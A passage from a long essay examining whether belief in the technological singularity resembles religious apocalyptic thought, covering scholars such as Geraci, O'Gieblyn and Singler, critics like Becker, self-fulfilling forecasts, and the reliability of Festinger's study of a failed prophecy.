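| A group that knows in advance | The faithful have received the revelation | People who understand exponential growth can see what is coming |

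These features fit the singularity claim unevenly. In Kurzweil's future nobody is judged, and anyone who lives long enough is saved. The nearest thing to a last judgement is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help to create it. Only the idea of merging with machines includes a transformed body. The last feature is the weakest match, because every expert claims to know something that other people don't.

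### The scholars and their evidence

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western technology developed partly out of Christian hopes. He describes how, from the Middle Ages onwards, some Christians valued the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam had lost, or to prepare for the millennium. He follows these ideas through to modern space engineers and AI researchers. This is good evidence about the inventors who recorded their religious motives, but an engineer today can want faster chips without sharing them.

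Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, named the modern version in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), which identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the world, the desire for a new heavenly one, and a purified body for living there. He finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Kurzweil. Moravec, for example, called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of dying. He expected people to escape it by copying their minds into machines, which would then spread thought across the universe in a "Mind Fire". Almost none of these writers believes in the God of the Bible.

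Geraci also studied how far the ideas had spread. In a survey reported in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so keen readers may have been more likely to answer, and people who read Kurzweil don't necessarily believe him. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed these claims before. Geraci says Western robotics research mostly doesn't depend on them.

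Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that the Western story is not the only one. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Nobody in these examples expects a machine to end history. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects how people receive robots, which is plausible, though comparing two countries that differ in so many other ways can't prove it.

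In her Guardian essay *God in the Machine*, Meghan O'Gieblyn (2017) traces transhumanism to Christian ideas. She finds the word "transhuman" in an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change in Dante's body as he rises through heaven. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, argued that people would use technology to raise the dead. In 1949 the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin proposed that a global network of machines would one day join human minds together. Intelligence would then explode in what he called the Omega Point, and humanity would merge with God. Two years later his friend Julian Huxley, a biologist, gave a lecture that presented much of this vision without God and called it "Transhumanism".

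O'Gieblyn calls Teilhard's Omega Point an "obvious precursor" of Kurzweil's Singularity. Fisher and Severini, who cite her later work, more cautiously describe strong resonances and a possible direct link. Teilhard's influence on Huxley is well supported, because the two men knew each other and Huxley was expanding on Teilhard's ideas. It is less certain that Huxley influenced Kurzweil's forecasts, which Kurzweil could have drawn from Moore's law and from Good.

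She also uses her own life as evidence. At Bible school she learned that history passes through stages and that we live in the second-to-last, just before Christ returns. A few years after losing her faith, she read Kurzweil, who also divides history into stages and puts us close to the end. She carried the book everywhere but hid it from other people, and eventually began searching her old study Bible for signs of the coming machines. Her experience shows that his forecast can meet the same need as a religion, though one person's experience can't show why most readers like Kurzweil.

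For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that contained that phrase. The best known came from a Twitter vice-president who had overheard a Lyft driver say he had had a great day because "I've been blessed by the algorithm". Most of the tweets were about everyday luck, including good music recommendations and videos that unexpectedly became popular. By her count, only 26 had specifically religious elements beyond the phrase, such as altars or praying hands.

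Singler finds that parody, metaphor and sincere statements about how the world works overlap in these tweets. A reader often can't tell which of them a tweet is, and the writer may not have decided. She doesn't claim that the phrase was changing how people thought, and the algorithms the tweets refer to are nothing like superintelligence.

Singler has also done fieldwork among people who take the singularity seriously. Her article *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) compares an optimistic group with a pessimistic one. As Geraci and Robinson summarise it, she finds anxiety at the root of both. The optimists long for a post-human future because they worry about the present, while the pessimists dread that future and worry about what comes next. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, contrasts a promise of rescue, in which technology mends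 a broken world and a mortal body, with the forecast that a superintelligence will destroy us all. Both predict an imminent break with the present.

Singler and Watts (2024) write in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI research can be seen as a millenarian project because its final goal, human-level AI, always seems to lie in the future. That description fits less well now that some executives say the singularity has begun.

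### Belief, metaphor and publicity

A few people mean messianic language literally, while others may use it to decorate a secular forecast or sell something. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who chaired the board of a Christian transhumanist association, told O'Gieblyn that "Technology has a role in the process of redemption". He thinks the first disciples expected the Kingdom of God on Earth, and that technology may help bring it about.

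Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2015. Its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Some commentators wondered whether it was a joke or a way to avoid tax, though Levandowski may well be sincere. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its funds, about $170,000, to a civil rights organisation. The sum had not changed since 2017, so the church had probably done little in that time. He reopened it in 2023 and said "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI, but he has produced little evidence of a congregation.

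Giulio Prisco, a founder of the Turing Church movement, writes that people will find gods among the stars, build gods, become gods and raise the dead. He also suggests using existing religions as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas based on science. He seems to believe this sincerely, and he has also thought about how to market it. He admits that most transhumanists would rather leave God out.

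Kurzweil is harder to classify. Asked "Does God exist?" in a documentary about his life, he answered, "Not yet". This sounds like a joke, but he also predicts that intelligence will spread out from Earth until it has reorganised the matter of the universe for computation. If something that powerful would count as God, his answer is also a forecast. Fisher and Severini say he is routinely coy when critics accuse him of religious argument. Geraci notes that he has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion.

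Kurzweil means it literally when he talks about raising the dead. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he keeps fifty boxes of his late father's letters, music and bills. He expects a future AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to produce a program he can talk to. He concedes that one can argue this would not be his father. In 2009 he predicted that by 2024 technology could return his body to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. However religious the hope behind these claims, they are forecasts about what engineers will build, and they can turn out to be wrong.

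Vinge rejected the comparison with religion early on. In the afterword to a 1986 novel, he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events was rising towards the year 2000 just as, in his view, objective evidence for a singularity was appearing.

Company leaders mostly avoid talk of gods, at least in the statements that have become famous. In 2021 Altman wrote that technology would soon produce an "unstoppable" and "unimaginably great" future. That promise is close to a millenarian one, though it contains nothing supernatural. Altman used to talk about the singularity unseriously over lunch, but this July he declared that it had come, a change that would interest Singler. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, warned in an October 2024 essay that it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms. He also makes very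 large promises about what AI will do for medicine, which suggests that a leader can make the same forecast without the religious language.

The National Catholic Reporter describes the language of Silicon Valley as increasingly religious, citing among other examples the prediction that "religion will be in trouble if we create other beings". That is a remark about the future of religion, and an atheist could make it. Anyone counting religious statements about AI will get much too high a number if they count remarks like this as professions of faith.

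### What the language can do

Critics say this way of talking might make people hurry, attract money and staff, or make present harms look small beside what is coming. The evidence for these effects varies widely, and most of it concerns the forecast rather than the religious tone.

Kurzweil helped found Singularity University, which opened at a NASA research park in California with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs. According to Geraci, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme, and the university used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. His ideas attracted sponsors and students, though a nine-week course at NASA with Google's backing would probably have been popular under a less dramatic name.

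Geraci also finds the ideas in American law and policy. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in support of a national nanotechnology programme, and the final text of a 2003 act included worries about cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. Four years later, a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a report on nanotechnology. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. But he doesn't show what Congress would have spent without that advocacy, and new materials and medicines were reason enough for many politicians to support the research.

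A more recent example of urgency came in late May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers signed a public statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, cited these warnings as he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. The statement had no religious content, so presumably the size of the danger and the standing of the signatories moved him.

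The claim that such language justifies present harms and expenses is mostly an allegation. The reasoning is that if AI will soon cure every disease, the power bill of a data centre or the loss of some jobs looks trivial. Geraci mentions critics who fear that hopes of this kind draw attention away from present-day problems, but in 2010 he thought it was too early to tell whether such hopes would damage social justice or environmental movements. The writer Adam Becker, as reported by Religion News Service, believes that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who predict utopia. Both groups make AI sound immensely powerful, which may help companies to raise money. But predictions of doom have also led to calls for a pause, which would cost those companies a great deal.

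Isolating the effect of the religious tone would require giving investors or job applicants the same forecast in two versions, one in plain words and one in the language of destiny and salvation, and comparing what they did. None of these cases allows that comparison. Geraci's examples are also older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so they provide little evidence about today's investors.

### How belief in inevitability feeds competition

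Presenting the Singularity as inevitable, when it depends on human choices, may have larger consequences than describing it in religious terms. Kurzweil has called it our "destiny". Fisher and Severini separate people who are certain that AI will transform society, such as Kurzweil, from people who think it only likely. They put Bostrom in the second group because he says the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible.

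Fisher and Severini find that writers can drop the religious vocabulary and still be certain about progress. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, keeps his distance from the singularity movement in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023), yet he treats exponential progress as beyond doubt. Sometimes he seems to regard it as a property of technology itself. At other times he explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Fisher and Severini think he avoids giving the universe a purpose only by giving technology a fate of its own. That is fair criticism of his first explanation but not of his second, because incentives can make an outcome very likely without fate, and people can change incentives.

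The argument about competition goes back to Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the advantages of superintelligent machines were so great that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable strengthens this pressure. Suppose the head of an AI company thinks AGI is coming whatever anyone does. Holding back would then only give a rival the lead, so the company builds as fast as it can. The rival sees this, takes it as proof that AGI is coming, and speeds up too. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

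Two companies will race to build something that is merely possible if it is very valuable, but believing that it is inevitable takes away a reason to stop. A chief executive who thinks that her company's withdrawal would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15% has a serious reason to withdraw. If she is sure that the outcome will be the same without her, she doesn't have that reason, however frightened she is. Fisher and Severini's study is historical and philosophical, so it doesn't measure how often companies act on this reasoning, but it does explain how people could sincerely fear a technology and still hurry to build it.

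Belief in the singularity can also affect the evidence for it. Bostrom wanted a sounder basis for his dates than Kurzweil's law, so in *Superintelligence* he used surveys of experts, most of whom expected human-level AI by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of these experts had already absorbed ideas from the singularity movement. They report that only 31% of the people approached for one survey replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who designed the polls. Researchers who think the question of human-level AI is silly are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The surveys are still evidence of what interested specialists thought, but they are not fully independent of the forecasts they seemed to confirm.

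### Expecting a rupture can cause one or prevent one

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences distinguishes two events that most writers treat as one. A technological singularity is a threshold in AI itself. A social singularity is a break in society that people cause because they expect that threshold. The social singularity could happen before AI reaches the threshold, or even if it never does.

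Predicting that superintelligence is inevitable can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, a mechanism the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, investors who expect superintelligence pay for the chips that might produce it. Governments that expect a rival to get superintelligence first may start an arms race, or even a war, before anyone has built it.

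The same expectation can also be self-defeating if people who fear the singularity organise against it. Jedlička points to early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and the contract rules on AI that Hollywood writers demanded in 2023. He thinks apocalyptic talk about AI can be a crucial part of the process, because people have a stronger reason to act on a technology that might save or end the world than on one that might make office work easier.

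He imagines society splitting into two blocs, one that depends on AI for its income and one that has lost work or independence because of it. His historical parallels are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. Neither movement stopped mechanisation. He acknowledges that their direct effects were often short-lived and uses them to illustrate a pattern, not to predict a result. A better parallel for successfully preventing a technology would be one that people gave up, or never built, because they feared it.

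Jedlička cites the military historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. This is a useful reply to the language of destiny, though a technology is harder to refuse when a rival may be adopting it.

His own concept is not easy to test. He says a social singularity begins when reactions to AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, but he doesn't say how powerful that is. Reactions could range from a single export ban, which redirects development a little, to a world war, which would redirect it a lot. He concedes that such upheavals are very hard to foresee. He makes a good case that expectations can change the outcome, but a weaker one that they will do so abruptly.

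### Testing a forecast that changes its own outcome

A forecast about AI can affect how AI develops, unlike an astronomer's forecast about an asteroid. A prediction can defeat itself, as in McDonough's example of Marx. Self-fulfilling predictions are a less obvious problem, because either of two opposite forecasts could prove accurate if people acted on it.

Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2035 is 20% if few people expect it, because investors then spend little, and 60% if most people expect it and pay for enough chips. Whichever of these two forecasts everyone believes would then be correct, even if the forecaster who made it understood the technology no better than the other. A forecaster's good record would therefore partly reflect how persuasive they had been.

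Suppose that governments ban the largest training runs whenever most people put the chance above 50%, and that the ban cuts the true chance to 5%. If most people believe a forecast of 60%, their belief triggers the ban, which makes the forecast wrong. If 2035 then passes quietly, that outcome will fit both a sceptic's explanation that the danger was imaginary and a believer's explanation that the warning worked.

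Forecasters can reduce the problem by stating their conditions, for example that spending on chips keeps growing at its present rate and no major government restricts training. The forecast has failed if those conditions hold and the predicted singularity doesn't occur, but it remains untested if a ban on training comes first.

People who call the singularity inevitable give up this protection, because they say that no such condition matters. A permanent ban would prove them wrong about inevitability, even if Good was right about what self-improving machines could do. If a singularity arrived after years of record spending, it would show that people could build the machines, but it would not show that they had to.

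A social singularity would be hard to score for a different reason. If two countries fought a ruinous war in 2031 over who would get superintelligence first, and the war destroyed the chip factories, it might well mark a break in history. But the singularity claim would still have failed, because fear of advanced AI would have caused the break, rather than the AI itself.

Comparing countries might eventually help separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the forecasts. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to keep developing and regulating AI differently. If AI advanced just as fast where governments restricted it as where they encouraged it, the case for inevitability would be stronger. The comparison would be rough, because a country that restricted its own laboratories could still draw on models, researchers and ideas from abroad.

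## Whether comparing the claim to a religion refutes it

Geraci and other scholars compare the singularity to religious belief in order to understand it. Many other people make the comparison to dismiss it, often by calling the singularity "the rapture of the nerds".

### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the phrase to the Scottish science fiction author Ken MacLeod, who helped to make it famous. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi's review of MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, quotes a slightly different version, "the Rapture for nerds", which a character in the novel uses to mock people who have turned themselves into machine minds. But in The WELL's online discussion *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charlie Stross reports that MacLeod says he got the phrase from somewhere else, though Stross couldn't remember where.

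Stross and his fellow novelist Cory Doctorow used "the rapture of the nerds" as the title of a comic novel (2012). Doctorow says on his website, Craphound, that they "nicked" the phrase from MacLeod (*Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)*, 2004). Neither meant it as pure contempt. Doctorow said in the WELL discussion that parts of the singularity story excite him as much as they do its keenest promoters. Stross thought that uploading everyone to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool", and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater".

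As an insult, the phrase implies that believers want to escape their bodies and are slightly ridiculous. Both could be true of every believer without affecting whether machines can improve themselves. In MacLeod's novel, the nerds are right about the Rapture, and the machine minds it produces are conscious.

### What Becker, Gebru and Torres infer

The science journalist Adam Becker makes the comparison at length in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he says that technology billionaires have found "almost a religious faith about how the world works". He says this faith convinces them that whatever makes them richer is also good for humanity, and gives them "moral absolution", a sense of meaning and the promise of overcoming every limit, including death. Becker traces these ideas partly to Christian millenarian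 thought of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and concludes that the billionaires shouldn't set the terms on which everyone else discusses the future.

Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* sums up the book as arguing that this vision is both implausible and morally fraught. The comparison with religion mostly supports the moral charge. For the charge of implausibility, Becker has separate arguments, which would be just as good if nobody in Silicon Valley had ever had a religious thought:

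- No science supports the claims about superintelligence.
- Growth has to end. If energy use keeps rising by 3% a year, people will need all the energy on Earth in a couple of hundred years and the Sun's entire output about a thousand years later.
- Superintelligence wouldn't solve climate change, because the main obstacle is political persuasion, not missing technology.

Becker's first point was easier to defend when he made it in April 2025 than it is after METR's work at Anthropic. The energy calculation rules out endless growth, but a rupture could be complete in twenty years. His climate point is good, and it fits the earlier evidence that people can delay a change however clever the machines are. But Becker adds that a superintelligence could solve the problem by taking over the world, and that would itself be a rupture.

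Altman had said he expected AGI within about four years. Becker predicted in reply that companies would announce it by then but would not really have it. Huang said in March 2026 that the industry had effectively reached AGI, which bears out the first part of that prediction. The second part will be hard to judge in 2029 unless someone first settles what AGI means.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Fisher and Severini list them among the critics who accuse Kurzweil of religious argument, but Gebru and Torres's main comparison is with eugenics. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenic tradition.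 They also argue there that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but can't properly test one whose uses nobody has defined.

Gebru and Torres infer from this that researchers should question whether to build AGI at all, which is a conclusion about what people ought to do. If they are right about testing, AGI would be more dangerous than its builders think, but that is no reason to expect it to arrive later or be less capable. The history of eugenics may help explain why some people want superintelligence, but it is not evidence about whether the returns ratio r is above 1.

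Bostrom is also listed among those who have called Kurzweil's argument religious. Yet he thinks an intelligence explosion is likely enough that he wrote a book about it, so a person can accept the comparison without accepting the continuity view.

### Resemblance to a prophecy

Critics rarely spell out how the comparison is supposed to refute the claim. The simplest argument would be that the singularity claim resembles a religious prophecy, religious prophecies are false, and so the singularity claim is false.

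Rejecting the singularity claim because it resembles a religion commits the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The Big Bang theory is a counterexample. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers accepted it after they found the radiation the Big Bang had left behind. Religious hopes can also come true by ordinary means. The Gospels describe restoring a blind man's sight as a miracle, and surgeons now restore sight every day by removing cataracts.

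The comparison is more useful when it leads to a particular bad premise. Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating returns over the whole history of the universe and treats the growth of order as the universe's purpose. Engineers can't check a claim about the universe's purpose, so it doesn't give them a reason to expect the law to hold in 2040. A critic who objects to this step has found a real gap in Kurzweil's reasoning, but the problem is missing evidence, and it would exist even if no religion had made a similar claim. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't use this step.

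### Belief that comforts or excites

A better argument is about why people believe in the singularity. If they believe in it because it comforts or excites them, they would probably believe in it whether or not it was coming, so their belief is poor evidence that it is.

This argument is sound but limited, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose a reader gives the singularity a 20% chance and then learns that a well-known engineer expects it. If the probability that the engineer would say so is 0.9 when the singularity is coming and 0.3 when it isn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 43%. If the engineer is so excited by the idea that the second probability is really 0.8, the estimate should rise only to about 22%. Discrediting the engineer therefore brings the estimate back almost to 20% but not below it, because unreliable testimony for a claim is not evidence against it.

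There is some reason to suspect forecasters of wishful thinking. The WELL discussion quotes Kevin Kelly's remark that utopian forecasters "always predict that it is going to happen before they die". Kurzweil, who predicts the singularity for 2045, will be 97 that year and is keen to live until then. But "always" is too strong, since Chalmers allowed that it could take centuries. People who expect superintelligence in 2300 also have less reason to write a popular book about it, so the best-known predictions would tend to have near dates even without wishful thinking.

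The argument doesn't affect measurements. A program that checks proofs accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what the proof's author hopes for, and an AI system either completes a 27-hour task or doesn't. But people have to interpret the measurements, and their wishes can influence how they do it. METR's guess that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's speedup is a judgement by a few people about evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's staff had expected a smaller acceleration, which is some evidence against wishful thinking, because people who are fooling themselves usually find what they were hoping for.

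#### Believers who expect catastrophe

Many believers expect AI to kill them, so comfort is an odd explanation for their belief. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would leave no survivors. In May 2023, Hinton left Google over his fears about AI and signed the statement on extinction. Fisher and Severini report that he attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and says he worries because he is "mildly depressed". He is admitting that temperament affects his view, but it makes him worry, which is the opposite of wishful thinking.

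Critics answer that apocalyptic belief has always contained both terror and rescue. Thelot compares fears about superintelligence with the war of Gog and Magog, which in Jewish thought is a final ordeal that leads to messianic redemption. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that Gebru and Torres see utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. Broderick (2012), a sympathetic writer who wrote the first full-length book on the singularity, largely agrees. He expects a secular mixture of apocalypse and Second Coming, and thinks people can't know beforehand which disasters to fear, because beyond the singularity there is "Merely — opacity".

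The comparison to religion fits well for people who think that AI will either destroy the world or perfect it, depending on what we do in the next few years. Their view includes an ordeal, a possible paradise and an important role for themselves. The comparison fits Yudkowsky and Soares's main forecast much less well, because in that forecast everyone dies and no one is redeemed.

If both hope and fear are signs of religious thinking, almost any forecast of a very large change will seem religious. Popper criticized Freud's and Adler's theories for fitting everyone in this way. The comparison to religion therefore can't help anyone tell a true forecast of a large change from a false one.

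### The record of failed prophecies

The remaining argument is that prophecies of a sudden end to the present age have always failed, so this one will probably fail too. Unlike the argument from resemblance, this statistical argument uses a good kind of reasoning, the same kind insurers use to price policies.

The trouble is in choosing what to count. An old rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has happened s times in n cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens next time is

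(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If the comparison class is 200 religious prophecies of the end, all of which failed, the chance is 1/202, or about 0.5%. If it is ten warnings by scientists about a danger they understood fairly well, three of which came true, the chance is 4/12, or about 33%. In these invented examples, the choice of class changes the answer by a factor of more than sixty.

Scientists' warnings have a mixed record. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. Warnings that a nuclear war was imminent have so far been wrong. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, but the epidemiologists who kept warning of a pandemic were right in 2020.

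A sensible way to choose a reference class is to ask why its forecasts succeeded or failed. A religious prophecy gives no physical reason for the event, so its failure is little evidence about a forecast that does. The intelligence explosion is a forecast about a feedback loop, and von Foerster's population curve and Szilard's chain reaction are two similar earlier forecasts. The loop behind von Foerster's curve eventually broke. Szilard's reaction needed each split atom to split more than one other, which happened with the right material. Two cases are too few to give a base rate, but they suggest asking whether the loop stays above its threshold.

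The record of failed prophecies is also weaker evidence about human extinction than about other ruptures. If a prophecy of extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone alive to check will find only failed ones, however dangerous the past was. This doesn't apply to ruptures that leave survivors, who could record that the prophecy came true.

### Festinger's flying saucer study

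Some people expect believers in the singularity to keep believing however many predicted dates pass. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter describe their study of the followers of Dorothy Martin. Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful.

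Neither came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had avoided publicity began phoning newspapers. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that people who have given up a lot for a belief find it painful to abandon, so they seek converts to reassure themselves. One follower, a doctor who had lost his job, told Riecken that night, "I can't afford to doubt."

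*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Thomas Kelly, 2025) argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date, sending letters to magazines, planning a book and pressing its beliefs on visiting teenagers. It broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in two dozen volumes of later teachings.

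The researchers also helped to produce the events they described. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he returned and declared that his doubts had gone. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

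Other studies had already failed to find the same pattern. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group in the early 1960s saw no burst of recruiting after the apocalypse it predicted didn't happen, and a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic. Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, played down the recruiting but kept the idea that such groups usually survive. Kelly disputes that idea too. Of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, he finds that two fell apart at once, one lost many of its members and one can't be traced. Surviving groups are also easier to find and study than those that vanish.

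The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly takes too narrow a view. He argues that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and that flaws in one study don't undermine cognitive dissonance in general. Kelly replies that only continued belief in the specific prophecy should count. Both are describing the same people, who gave up the date but kept the world view. The study is therefore poor evidence that missed dates make believers more fervent, but what happened to Martin suggests that a missed date may leave the underlying belief intact.

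### Revising a date or protecting a belief

Keeping the underlying belief can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of superintelligence in each of the next five years, and 50% to some later date or never. If three years pass without it, 70 points of the original probability remain, 20 of them in the last two years. The chance of meeting the five-year deadline has fallen from 50% to about 29%, and her even-odds date has moved later. She hasn't made excuses to move it, because anyone who reasons correctly about an event that hasn't happened yet will tend to push its date back.

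The forecaster's confidence should also change. If she says "an even chance within five years" and is still saying it twenty years later, she has made at least four separate forecasts that failed. If the odds had been even each time, the chance of four failures in a row would be one in sixteen. She may have been unlucky, but she should acknowledge that a faulty method is a better explanation.

The timing of a revision helps tell the two apart. Martin produced her explanation within hours of the failure, when she had no other choice. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later about two years before its original scenario could have failed, then moved them back earlier when METR's report appeared. People who are protecting a date don't usually give it up two years early, though revising in both directions doesn't prove the forecasts are good.

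Another sign is a prediction whose meaning changes after its date has passed. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, later suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping his date of 2045 so far, but his recent description of merging with machines is so loose that it would also cover the printing press. If he counts a merger that loosely defined as success in 2045, he will be doing much the same thing as Laughead.

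### Motives on the other side

Sceptics have motives too. A professor whose skills AI might soon replace has a reason to hope that it can't. The continuity view is comforting because people who believe it needn't worry, change careers or support drastic laws. Companies selling shares benefit when the future seems big and exciting, and critics selling books benefit when their opponents seem influential and foolish.

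Believers have also attacked critics' motives. In Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), Scott Alexander objects to a critic who seemed to treat better health as a concern of privileged white men. He suggests that the critic doesn't really believe in thinking about the future "except as a way of sending the right class signals". His objection is good, because someone with chronic pain would want health technology whoever else supported it. But his explanation of the critic's view is a guess about motive, and the critic could just as easily guess that Alexander defends futurists because they are his friends.

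The investor Marc Andreessen, who is in the pro-AI camp, makes the same kind of argument. Fisher and Severini quote him describing people who warn about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", the latter being chief executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. A financial motive is not much of a guide to whether executives' statements are true, since Becker uses it to explain why they promise paradise and Andreessen uses it to explain why they predict disaster.

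Critics have treated the saucer study the same way. A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post, points out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then sought converts to it. The psychologists would then be a better example of their theory than the saucer group was. Kelly mentions that Festinger grew up with a militantly atheist father, which might explain why he wanted believers to look foolish. But the case against the book depends on the researchers' own notes, so his father's beliefs don't affect its strength.

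Motives still help us decide how much weight to give someone's word, especially when a person says something that goes against their interests or their known views. Altman had strong commercial reasons to say that AI was spreading quickly, but he called its spread surprisingly slow. Narayanan is best known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, but he now makes an exception for recursive self-improvement. Both remarks are better evidence than a prediction of paradise from someone who profits when investors believe it.
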